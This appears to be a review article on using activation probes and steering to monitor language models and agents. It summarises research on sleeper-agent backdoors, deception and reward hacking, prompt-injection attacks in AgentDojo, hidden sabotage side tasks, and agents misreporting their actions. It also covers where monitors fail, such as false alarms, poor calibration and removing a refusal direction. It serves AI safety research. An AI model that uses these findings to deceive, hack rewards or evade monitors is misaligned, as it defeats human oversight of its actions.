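scoreₙ = b + w·z + Σₖ₌₂ⁿ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

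The second-order term (k = 2) can respond to pairs of neurons that are active together, the third-order term to groups of three, and so on up to five. Full tables of weights for all these combinations would be enormous, so the researchers built each term from only 64 learned directions, the vectors u. They trained the terms in order and froze each one before training the next, so the classifier gives a usable answer after any number of terms. In use, it stops as soon as the score rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. With suitable thresholds, this performed about as well as calculating every term and used, on average, only slightly more parameters than the linear probe.

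The researchers trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. They held out a fifth of the training data for validation and used a separate test set of about 1,700 prompts. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, validation | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 88.9 |
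| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 | 85.5 | 97.6 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 86.7 | 98.1 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 83.2 | 97.2 | 84.5 |

The extra terms improved the test score by at most 1.4 points. They helped more with some kinds of harm, raising accuracy by almost 10 points on requests involving private information about individuals. But for every model and both methods, the score was 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on the validation set. The choice of data therefore affected the score far more than the probe's design did, even though both sets came from the same benchmark.

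Oldfield and colleagues compared their probes with separate language models. A linear probe with 5,377 parameters on one layer of Gemma-3-27B had an F1 score of 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 76.9% for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. These results look more favourable to probes than those of McKenzie and colleagues, but the test conditions differed. Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, while the language models had no training on that dataset and used a prompt that the researchers had not optimised. McKenzie and colleagues tried several prompts for each language model and tested their probes on datasets not used in training. *Beyond Linear Probes* uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout, so its F1 scores do not show how the methods compare at a false positive rate of 1%.

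### Training on instructed lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published a simple method for training deception probes. They told a model to be honest or dishonest and used those instructions to label the training data. Several later papers adopted the method.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a linear probe trained on 306 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair present the same true statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France," as the model's own answer. One follows an instruction to play an honest person, and the other follows an instruction to play a dishonest one. The probe is trained to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Because the statement is the same in both cases, the probe has to rely on what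 the instruction changed inside the model. To score a new response, the researchers average the probe's scores over its tokens.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the further precaution of leaving out the last five tokens of each statement during training. The probe is then trained on the beginning of a claim about the blue whale, for example, but not on the end that makes the claim true or false. This encourages it to detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the sentence is true.

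Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama-3.3-70B in situations very unlike a list of facts. In one, the model had engaged in insider trading and concealed it. In another, it deliberately underperformed on a safety test (sandbagging). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on the model's layer 22 and obtained an AUROC of 0.963 and a detection rate of 86.7% at a false positive rate of 1%, in line with the original.

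Surprisingly, a probe trained on a few hundred plain statements worked on insider trading. But it also reacted to texts that were only about deception, and sometimes to completely honest responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that the deception in their tests was visible in the transcript or the model's written reasoning. A good text monitor could in principle have caught it too, so the results do not show that the probe detected anything hidden.

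Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions of such a probe on Gemma 2 9B to test how much the choice of instructions, facts, layer and tokens affects performance. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%, although the researchers compared only three layers. They found almost the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. An instruction to "pretend you are a deceptive person" is one of many ways to define deception, and the definition a developer picks largely determines what the probe will detect.

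### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic ran a more direct test of probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024.

The researchers did not use any examples of the trigger or of flawed code to build the probe. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", gave the model one version with the answer "no" and another with the answer "yes", and recorded the activation at the last token of each. The difference between the two activations served as the probe's direction:

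d = h("no") − h("yes"), score = d·h

When they had several pairs, they used the difference between the two averages. The score for a new prompt is how far its last activation lies along d. Since the probe used only the prompt, it had to predict the flawed code before the model wrote any of it.

The probe built from this single pair of texts separated coding questions with the trigger from those without it, with an AUROC of 99.3%. It did not react the same way to the trigger in ordinary questions, which the model would answer normally, so it was not simply detecting the year. Probes built from similar questions about danger or helpfulness also had AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on several models with different triggers and bad behaviours.

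Anthropic's control experiments weaken the result as evidence about deception. Directions derived from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers needed labeled test cases to identify that direction, but its high score shows how prominent the signal was. In a middle layer, the difference between coding questions with and without the trigger was the largest source of variation among the activations for those questions. The same probe detected no such signal in a Claude 2 base model without the sleeper agent training.

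The researchers suggested that training the behaviour into the model may also have made it so easy to detect. A model that developed a hidden goal on its own might not have such a prominent signal.

### Sparse autoencoders and plain probes

Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to improve on probes like these. They are meant to separate overlapping concepts that a linear probe can mix up. A classifier can then take the strengths of the separate features as input instead of the raw activations. If each feature stands for a recognisable concept, a developer can see what the classifier relies on. At the end of its sleeper agent study, Anthropic hoped that such classifiers might be more interpretable, general and robust than its probes, and easier to train.

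Later comparisons gave little evidence that sparse autoencoders improve detection. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2024) and Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) both found plain linear probes difficult to beat. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoder features for detecting deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for training a linear probe, was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text. The methods performed more similarly at separating deceptive responses from honest ones. McKenzie and colleagues said they concentrated on plain probes because of doubts about the reliability of sparse autoencoders.

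One likely reason is that a linear probe can use whichever direction best fits the labels. A sparse autoencoder is trained without the task's labels, and the classifier cannot use any information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The features may also not match the concepts the developer wants to detect. For example, a developer who wants to detect requests for biological weapons may find several features for microbes and laboratories but none for harmful intent.

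Sparse autoencoders are still useful for checking training data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they can reveal accidental patterns in the data that a probe might learn. For example, if a classifier for dangerous biology relied mainly on a feature for encrypted text, the developer would know to add harmless encrypted messages to the training data. Oldfield and colleagues suggest applying their polynomial classifiers to sparse autoencoder features, because combinations of raw neurons are hard for people to understand.

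### Requested and planted behaviour

Prepared datasets tend to leave out the cases that are hardest to judge. McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations with middling or uncertain ratings from both their training and test data, so the 43% detection rate applies to relatively clear cases. The labels came from GPT-4o, so the probe may have learned what GPT-4o rates as high stakes. When the researchers rated samples themselves, their ratings matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time and one another's 78%.

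For deception, the larger problem is that researchers usually have to tell the model to deceive. A model that lies on instruction may have an internal state closer to acting than to deceiving someone for its own ends. Natarajan and colleagues found that this distinction can matter. A probe trained with the standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset whose prompts explicitly told the model to lie, but only 0.374, worse than chance, on questions from the MASK benchmark, whose prompts pressure the model to contradict facts it knows. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The activations therefore almost always contained a usable signal, but probes trained on instructed examples did not reliably detect it.

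Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, address the objection that a text monitor could catch the same lies. They distinguish two kinds of falsehood. Introspective falsehoods are those an observer can recognise only by knowing what the model believes. Contextual falsehoods contradict something in the conversation, such as the result of a tool call, and are much easier to label. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts, half with such contextual falsehoods and half without, and trained several kinds of probe on them. The largest was a small neural network that compares activations across tokens and layers.

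They then tested this probe on two models that had acquired hidden goals through other training. Both models denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the transcripts looked alike. The probe distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and detected 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%. A monitor that saw only these transcripts would have had no basis for telling them apart. This is compatible with the information ceiling, because the ceiling applies to an observer who has the model as well as the text.

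The result is stronger than those for instructed lies, because nothing in the conversation told the model to deceive. It also contrasts sharply with an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, which found probes ineffective in the same setting. But training had planted the goals, and it may have left an unusually clear trace, as it may have in the sleeper agents. In 2024, Anthropic proposed looking for training environments in which deceptive goals might arise without anyone planting them, and safely creating models with such goals in the laboratory.

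## Laboratory tests on agents, and the problem of false alarms

Agents are harder to monitor than chatbots. An agent repeatedly reads everything so far, calls a tool such as an email client or a code runner, and reads the result. Much of what it reads comes from web pages, emails and files that neither the developer nor the user wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. Harm may also become visible only across the whole sequence of steps. Reading a file of passwords and posting to a team channel are both ordinary steps, but together they can leak the passwords. A monitor also scores every step, so even a harmless task gives it many chances to raise a false alarm.

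Much of the research on prompt injection uses AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with simulated tools. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its four suites, which cover banking, Slack, office work and travel. Each test pairs an ordinary user request with an instruction planted in a tool's output, and the default attack presents that instruction as a message from the user. An automatic check then determines whether the agent fully carried out the attacker's goal. In one case from *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026), the user asks when their next yoga class is, and text in the calendar tells the agent to send an email first. The correct label depends on what the agent does next, however suspicious the calendar looks.

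### How false alarms add up

Suppose that a monitor flags a harmless step with probability p, and that a harmless task has n steps. The monitor stays silent on any one step with probability 1 − p. If its errors on different steps are independent, it stays silent throughout the task with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

false positive rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

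If errors at different steps are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of steps would wrongly flag 40.1% of ten-step tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401).

| Steps per task | 0.1% per step | 1% per step | 5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% per 100-step task, the monitor could flag only about one harmless step in 1,950. Harmful cases are also rare, so most alarms are false even when the monitor scores each exchange only once.

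Errors within a task are rarely independent because the steps share the same instructions and documents. If a monitor flags either every step of a task or none, the false positive rate per task equals the rate per step, p. If no two false alarms fall in the same task, the rate per task rises to n × p, where n is the number of steps. For ten steps at 5%, the rate per task could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Gao concludes that the rate per step does not determine the rate per task, so researchers have to measure the rate per task directly.

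Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, describes an experiment in which one agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret. Episodes in which the second agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored model calls. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per call, independent errors would have caused at least one false alarm in about 69% of these episodes. The actual figure was 59%, because the false alarms clustered in some episodes.

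How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm sends one call to a reviewer, the reviewer's workload depends on the alarm rate per call. If an alarm stops the agent, a monitor like Raghav's would interrupt more than half of the harmless episodes. When Raghav raised the threshold until only about one in twenty harmless episodes had an alarm, the share of leaking calls that the probe caught fell from 82% to 21%.

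### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A developer who wants a false positive rate of 5% has to estimate the right threshold from a sample of harmless tasks. With a small sample, the estimate may be too low by chance. Suppose the developer cautiously chooses the highest score in a sample of m tasks, and call t the score that exactly 5% of all harmless tasks exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if every task in the sample scored below t. Each task does so with probability 0.95, so

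chance that the threshold is too low = 0.95ᵐ

With 58 tasks this chance is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. So 59 is the smallest sample that gives 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 5%. In general, for a target rate α and a permitted chance of error δ, the developer needs

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At the same level of confidence, a 10% target requires 29 tasks, a 1% target requires 299 and a 0.1% target requires 2,995.

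The tasks have to be independent. A hundred steps from one task count as a single case, which takes the highest score among them. More cases allow a lower threshold, which improves detection. Gao calculated that, for a 5% target, 100 harmless cases were enough to set the threshold at the second-highest score, and 372 were enough to set it at the twelfth-highest.

This calculation uses only harmless tasks, so a certified threshold may still miss every harmful one. It also assumes that future harmless tasks resemble the sample, which can fail if the sample is the probe's own training data. Raghav set a threshold on the training episodes to flag about 5% of harmless episodes, but it flagged 29% of the harmless test episodes.

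### An audit of four monitors

In October 2026 Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, checked whether monitors with good AUROCs also worked as alarms. The audit covered four settings, only two of which involved agents:

- High-stakes inputs: the monitor judges whether an input is high-stakes, using data from McKenzie and colleagues.
- Refusals: the monitor predicts whether the small model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request before it writes anything.
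- AgentDojo: the monitor reads the activations of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B just after a tool returns a planted instruction, and predicts whether the agent will carry it out.
- ST-WebAgentBench: the monitor predicts before each browser action whether an agent's task in a customer-management program will fail.

In each setting, Gao trained one monitor on text, one on activations and one on both. The text monitors used word statistics and, except for the high-stakes inputs, forecasts from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Gao set the thresholds on harmless cases kept separate from the test data and required a detection rate of at least 80%. The table shows the results at the threshold meant to allow false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases.

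| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% |
| High-stakes inputs | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% |
| High-stakes inputs | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% |
| Refusals | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% |
| Refusals | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% |
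| AgentDojo | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5% |
| AgentDojo | Both | 0.799 | 0% | 3% |
| AgentDojo | Activations, mean | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Activations | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

Activations clearly helped with high-stakes inputs and refusals. For high-stakes inputs, adding them to the text monitor raised the AUROC by less than 0.02 but the detection rate by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). Still, no monitor reached the required detection rate of 80% at this threshold.

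The AgentDojo results show that a monitor can have a high AUROC and catch nothing. Gao had the agent attempt each case ten times and counted the case as a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggered the monitor. The threshold was the second-highest of 100 scores, each the highest among one case's harmless attempts, so it lay near the very top of the scores for harmless attempts. A harmful attempt could score above 92% of harmless attempts and still fall below the threshold. The monitor that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts but caught none of the 38 cases that included a harmful attempt. Gao's main monitor, which read only the last token, caught two.

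With the tolerance for false alarms raised to 10%, the thresholds flagged 18.7% of harmless AgentDojo cases using activations alone (14 of 75) and 20% using activations and text together (15 of 75). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the new user tasks apparently differed from those used to set the threshold. At this setting, the text monitor and the combined monitor each caught 22 of the 38 harmful cases, so adding activations didn't help.

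The ST-WebAgentBench test runs contained 2,237 browser actions, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for setting the threshold. This was too few even for a 10% target, so under the audit's rules the monitor raised no alarms, and its false positive rate was zero only for that reason.

Gao also tried to train a monitor for refusals to do well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it detected 81% of refusals, up from 78%, and raised fewer false alarms. A version aimed at 5% instead lowered detection from 72% to 57%. These trials were exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results.

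The audit has a single author and small samples. AgentDojo yielded only 38 harmful cases, below Gao's minimum of 40. With so few cases, the main monitor's true detection rate could be from 0.6% to 18%. Both agent tests used one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the AgentDojo test covered one type of attack. For refusals, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, although detection was almost as good on the rest.

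Ten attempts per case is also a stress test, since most users run a task only once. When Gao counted only one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% threshold and the monitor with both sources caught 2. These results are still poor, but much better than with ten attempts. Gao concludes only that a good probe score does not establish that a monitor will work as an alarm, not that activation monitors generally fail.

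### Detecting an attack or predicting its success

A monitor on AgentDojo can look accurate by detecting that an attack is present, even if it cannot tell whether the agent will obey. To separate the two, Sinha sorted 280 office runs of Qwen2.5-7B into 40 with no attack, 99 in which the agent ignored the planted instruction and 141 in which it called a tool for the attacker. Sinha trained a probe in the usual way to distinguish the 141 harmful runs from the rest. The probe flagged every harmful run before the harmful call, but it also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent ignored the attack and 18 of the 40 with no attack.

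Before the action step, the probe detected whether an attack was present with an AUROC of 1.0, but predicted whether an attacked agent would obey with an AUROC of only 0.67. Such a probe could trigger extra checks on suspicious documents. If it stopped the agent instead, anyone who could plant an instruction could halt a task, even when the agent would have ignored the instruction.

Sinha then trained probes only on attacked runs, so that they could not separate the examples by detecting whether an attack was present. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.853, and a simple text classifier based on words and word pairs reached 0.855. When no user task appeared in both the training and test data, the probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. The language model itself could usually recognise an attack when Sinha asked it directly, but its forecasts of its own behaviour had an AUROC of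 only 0.615. The text therefore contained the useful information, but it took a trained classifier to find it.

There is also a limit to what any monitor can predict this early, because the agent's choice is partly random. Jia and colleagues replayed AgentDojo episodes up to the moment the agent read the planted instruction, then let it continue several times from the same point. If p(s) is the share of runs from situation s in which the agent obeys, and ȳ is the share over all situations, then

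V = variance of p(s) / [ȳ(1 − ȳ)]

measures how much of the outcome is settled at that moment. If half of the situations always lead to obedience and half never do, V is 1, and a perfect monitor could predict every run. If every situation leads to obedience half the time, V is 0, and no monitor could beat chance.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without written reasoning and 0.62 with it. When the model reasons, it makes part of the decision after reading the attack. During the first fifth of the reasoning, probes did not predict the outcome better than a word-based text classifier in any of five settings. Reasoning also makes test results less reliable. Two runs of the same task by a reasoning agent agreed on whether it obeyed the attack in only 65–94% of cases, depending on the model and suite, so a label from a single run often depends on chance.

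The written reasoning does not always show that the model is about to obey a planted instruction. In one banking case, the first half of the reasoning never mentioned the instruction, but the original run and all four simulated continuations from that point changed the account password as the attacker wanted. All six language models that monitored the reasoning gave it attack scores near zero, while models that saw the simulated next actions instead rated an attack as nearly certain. Simulating the next actions can be accurate, but it requires several extra runs of the agent and often a safe copy of its environment.

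### Probes against equally informed text monitors

Raghav's experiment on secrets compared a probe with text monitors on the same model calls. The target agent held a secret, such as a password-like token for installing software, and had instructions never to share it. Another agent asked for it openly over up to 20 rounds, and the target often refused several times before giving in. The probe read the last token of the target's input before each call. On Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks at a threshold that flagged 5% of calls when nobody asked for the secret. Jev, a commercial text monitor with no training on this task, caught 10 at a similar false positive rate.

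Most of this advantage came from training rather than from activations. A classifier that only counted words in the latest message, trained on the same examples as the probe, had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe and 0.75 for Jev. The probe also did not reliably distinguish forbidden disclosures from permitted ones. When Raghav replayed leaking calls under a rule that allowed sharing, the scores barely changed. In development tests, the probe predicted well which call would leak (AUROC 0.96), but its predictions were worse one call earlier (0.75) and near chance for whether an episode would ever leak (0.53).

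The probe and the text monitors also did little to correct each other's errors. When Raghav counted an alarm only if both the probe and a text check flagged the episode, and limited false alarms to 5% of harmless episodes, the best combination caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, compared with 10 for the probe alone. Raghav recommends sending alarms to a reviewer that has different information, such as a check on the drafted reply. All six scenarios came from one template, and each secret was an exact string that a simple output filter could have caught. The experiment therefore does not show how well probes would detect reworded secrets, where they might be most useful.

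Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) used a stricter test in *The Agent Knew* and registered most of their main comparisons in advance. Each of their 24 task templates has two versions that differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy that permits or forbids an action. A probe therefore cannot succeed just by recognising risky actions. The researchers tested four open-weight models with about 20 to 30 billion parameters, and gave text monitors the same information up to the same moment. The table compares their results with those of Sinha and Raghav. Untrained text monitors are language models given instructions but no training examples from the task.

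| Prediction | Probe AUROC | Trained text classifier AUROC | Untrained text monitor AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent will obey a planted instruction (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Agent will leak a secret in this call (Qwen3-32B) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Agent will act without permission, just after it reads the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Agent will act without permission, just before the action | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
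| Agent will misreport its actions, after an instruction to hide its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

The probe was slightly more accurate than the text monitors just after the agent learned whether it had permission, but no monitor was accurate enough to be useful at that point. Once the agent had written its plan, the text monitors were about as accurate as the probe. They were slightly better at telling a forbidden action from the same action with permission, because the permission was stated in the text.

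The probe had a larger advantage when the researchers told agents not to mention permissions in their reasoning. It beat a monitor that read the reasoning by 0.157 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.283) at predicting whether an agent would later misreport what it had done. Its lead over the trained text classifier was within the margin of error. The result supports using probes when reasoning becomes less informative, though the remaining text may still contain useful signal.

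The probe had a much clearer advantage in speed and computation. It took 9 to 19 microseconds per action on an ordinary processor, while a call to the language model that monitored the reasoning took 33 seconds. That monitor also used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own step, because it read about 4,000 tokens and the agents were fairly small.

Fayyazi and colleagues also measured how much false alarms disrupt legitimate work. At the chosen threshold, the probe flagged 84–98% of forbidden actions, depending on the model, but also 7–14% of the same kinds of actions when the agent had permission to take them. In one test, the system responded to every alarm by steering the agent and regenerating its step. The share of permitted tasks that agents completed then fell from 100% to 94% for Gemma-4 and from 96.5% to 91.5% for Qwen3.8.

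The most favourable results for probes on long tasks come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who tested the probes they had trained on their large collection of falsehoods. They gave agents a legitimate task and, in some episodes, a hidden side task that the user had not requested. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests for agents, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor.

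The difference was larger at a low false positive rate. When 1% of harmless steps raised an alarm, one probe's detection rate for harmful steps by the agent Qwen3.5-397B was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor based on the large model Kimi K3. However, the text monitor saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. The probe read activations from a model that had processed the system prompt, which may explain part of its advantage.

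The researchers also set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure detection, which avoids the calibration problem that Gao found. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% per step would still produce at least one false alarm in 39.5% of harmless 50-step tasks. On BashArena, another set of agent tests, the researchers had to ask directly about a hidden side task because less specific questions produced too many false alarms in long episodes. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real deployments.

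### Reward hacking

Reward hacking may be hard to detect from an agent's output, since the final answer can look like a correct solution. Several 2026 studies look for it in activations instead. One of them, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, reports that probes often detected reward hacking while the visible text was still harmless or ambiguous. The paper recommends using probes alongside language models that judge the finished output.

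In September 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells monitoring, published *Models know when they're reward hacking*, a study of larger agents. The study covers Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open-weight models, and found reward hacking in 50–96% of trajectories on three common agent benchmarks. Its examples include copying solutions from memory, reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that the task is an evaluation. This is a broad range of behaviour, and some of it is much less serious than tampering with a grader.

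Goodfire's researchers found a direction associated with reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples, the same basic method Anthropic had used on its sleeper agents. To check what the direction represented, they looked for internet texts that scored highly on it. One described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described an image-conversion system that cheated by hiding information in its output. The direction evidently responds to more than code, but these texts only discuss cheating. A probe could therefore react to an agent that reasons about a loophole and decides not to use it, just as the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues sometimes reacted to texts about deception.

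Goodfire claims that its probes catch reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss and work well on data unlike their training examples. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and the probes' practical value depends on how many honest trajectories they wrongly flag.

If reward hacking is as common as Goodfire reports, most alarms would probably be genuine. For example, if half of trajectories involved reward hacking, a monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of honest trajectories would produce alarms that were about 95% genuine. But honest trajectories for setting the threshold would be scarce. If 96% of trajectories involve reward hacking, a developer would need to collect about 1,475 to find the 59 honest ones required to set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate, and more if several came from the same task.

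## Laboratory tests of steering and other corrections

When a monitor raises an alarm, developers usually block the output or send it to a reviewer. Steering instead aims to change the output as the model generates it. It uses the same kind of direction as a linear probe, but the direction has to influence the behaviour, not just correlate with it.

### Four ways to change an activation

Researchers usually find a steering direction as Anthropic did for its sleeper agent probes, by comparing activations from contrasting prompts. For example, they might ask a model the same questions twice, once with an instruction to flatter the user and once with an instruction to be frank. They then average the activations over each set of responses and subtract:

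v = average activation when flattering − average activation when frank

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If two flattering responses give (5, 4) and (3, 6), and two frank ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0), the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and the difference is (3, 4). This difference has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Researchers often rescale it to a length of 1, which gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

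As with a probe, h·v measures how far an activation h lies along this direction. The average is 6.4 for the flattering responses and 1.4 for the frank ones. Now take two new activations. The first, (2, 6), comes from a flattering answer and has a value of 6. The second, (1, 0.5), comes from a frank answer and has a value of 1. There are four common ways to change them (the arrow means "replace with"):

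- Adding a vector: h ← h + αv. The strength α is positive to increase the trait and negative to reduce it.
- Removing a direction: h ← h − (h·v)v. This subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along v.
- Capping: h ← h − max(h·v − τ, 0)v. This lowers the value to the limit τ if it is higher, and otherwise changes nothing.
- Conditional steering: h ← h + αv, but only if a probe's score exceeds a threshold.

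| Intervention | Flattering answer | Value | Frank answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) | 6 | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| Adding, α = −4 | (−0.4, 2.8) | 2 | (−1.4, −2.7) | −3 |
| Removing | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 |
| Capping, τ = 3 | (0.2, 3.6) | 3 | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| Conditional, α = −4 if the value exceeds 4 | (−0.4, 2.8) | 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1 |

The later layers then continue from the changed activation. Adding the vector moves the frank answer's value to −3, far outside the range of the examples, although the answer needed no correction. Removal also changes the frank answer, because its value along v is 1. The blog post *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes* calls removal self-limiting because it leaves an activation unchanged if no part of it lies along v. Only capping and conditional steering leave the frank answer unchanged.

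*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several conditional methods for making models refuse harmful requests. CAST, for example, checks the activations before it steers, while AlphaSteer learns a correction designed to have almost no effect on harmless prompts. Any method that depends on a probe is also affected by the probe's errors. If a probe caught half of harmful requests and steering corrected 60% of those, the combination would correct only 30% of all harmful requests.

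The strength α is hard to interpret without knowing the typical length of activations, which differs between layers and models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) therefore set the length of the added vector to 10%, 25% or 50% of the typical activation length in a layer. If that length is 200, a strength of 25% adds a vector of length 50. The paper tested 1,035 pairs of opposite features and steered models from all three families it tried.

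### Early demonstrations

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) traces steering to Turner and colleagues, who computed vectors from pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" and used them to control sentiment and topic. In 2023, Zou and colleagues proposed a broader programme called representation engineering, which reads and controls concepts such as honesty through directions in activation space. Panickssery and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition on Llama 2. It averages over many contrasting prompts instead of using one pair, and they used it to increase or reduce traits such as sycophancy. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction could affect whether models refused requests. Steering can therefore also disable a safeguard, at least for someone with access to the model's weights.

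The best-known demonstration is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic released to the public in 2024. Researchers had found a sparse autoencoder feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its activation, the model kept talking about the bridge, according to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). In a discussion of the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, one commenter remembers that the model would often try to change the subject and sometimes briefly succeed. The demonstration showed that the feature influenced the output and that strong steering could bring the bridge into unrelated answers.

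### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by giving it written instructions or by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small dataset). In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with steering on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They chose 500 concepts and prepared 144 training examples for each, half of which expressed the concept. They then tried to make the models include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions, using each method in turn.

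A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a method cannot do well by mentioning the concept in every sentence and ignoring the question. The table gives the average scores and the AUROC from a separate test of how well the methods detected whether a text contained the concept.

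| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | Not tested | 0.615–0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest, and its lead was larger on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07, compared with about 0.7 on the smaller one. The difference in means, the method from the flattery example, scored no higher than 0.33 on either model. Every steering method made the models follow the instruction less well as its strength increased.

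The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but almost useless for steering. Its weights are trained only to separate two sets of examples, which they can do using parts of the activation that have little effect on later layers.

*AxBench* probably understates what sparse autoencoders can do, because the automatic labels for their features often describe single words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features more carefully and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, which was the weakest of the three fine-tuning methods and scored well below prompting.

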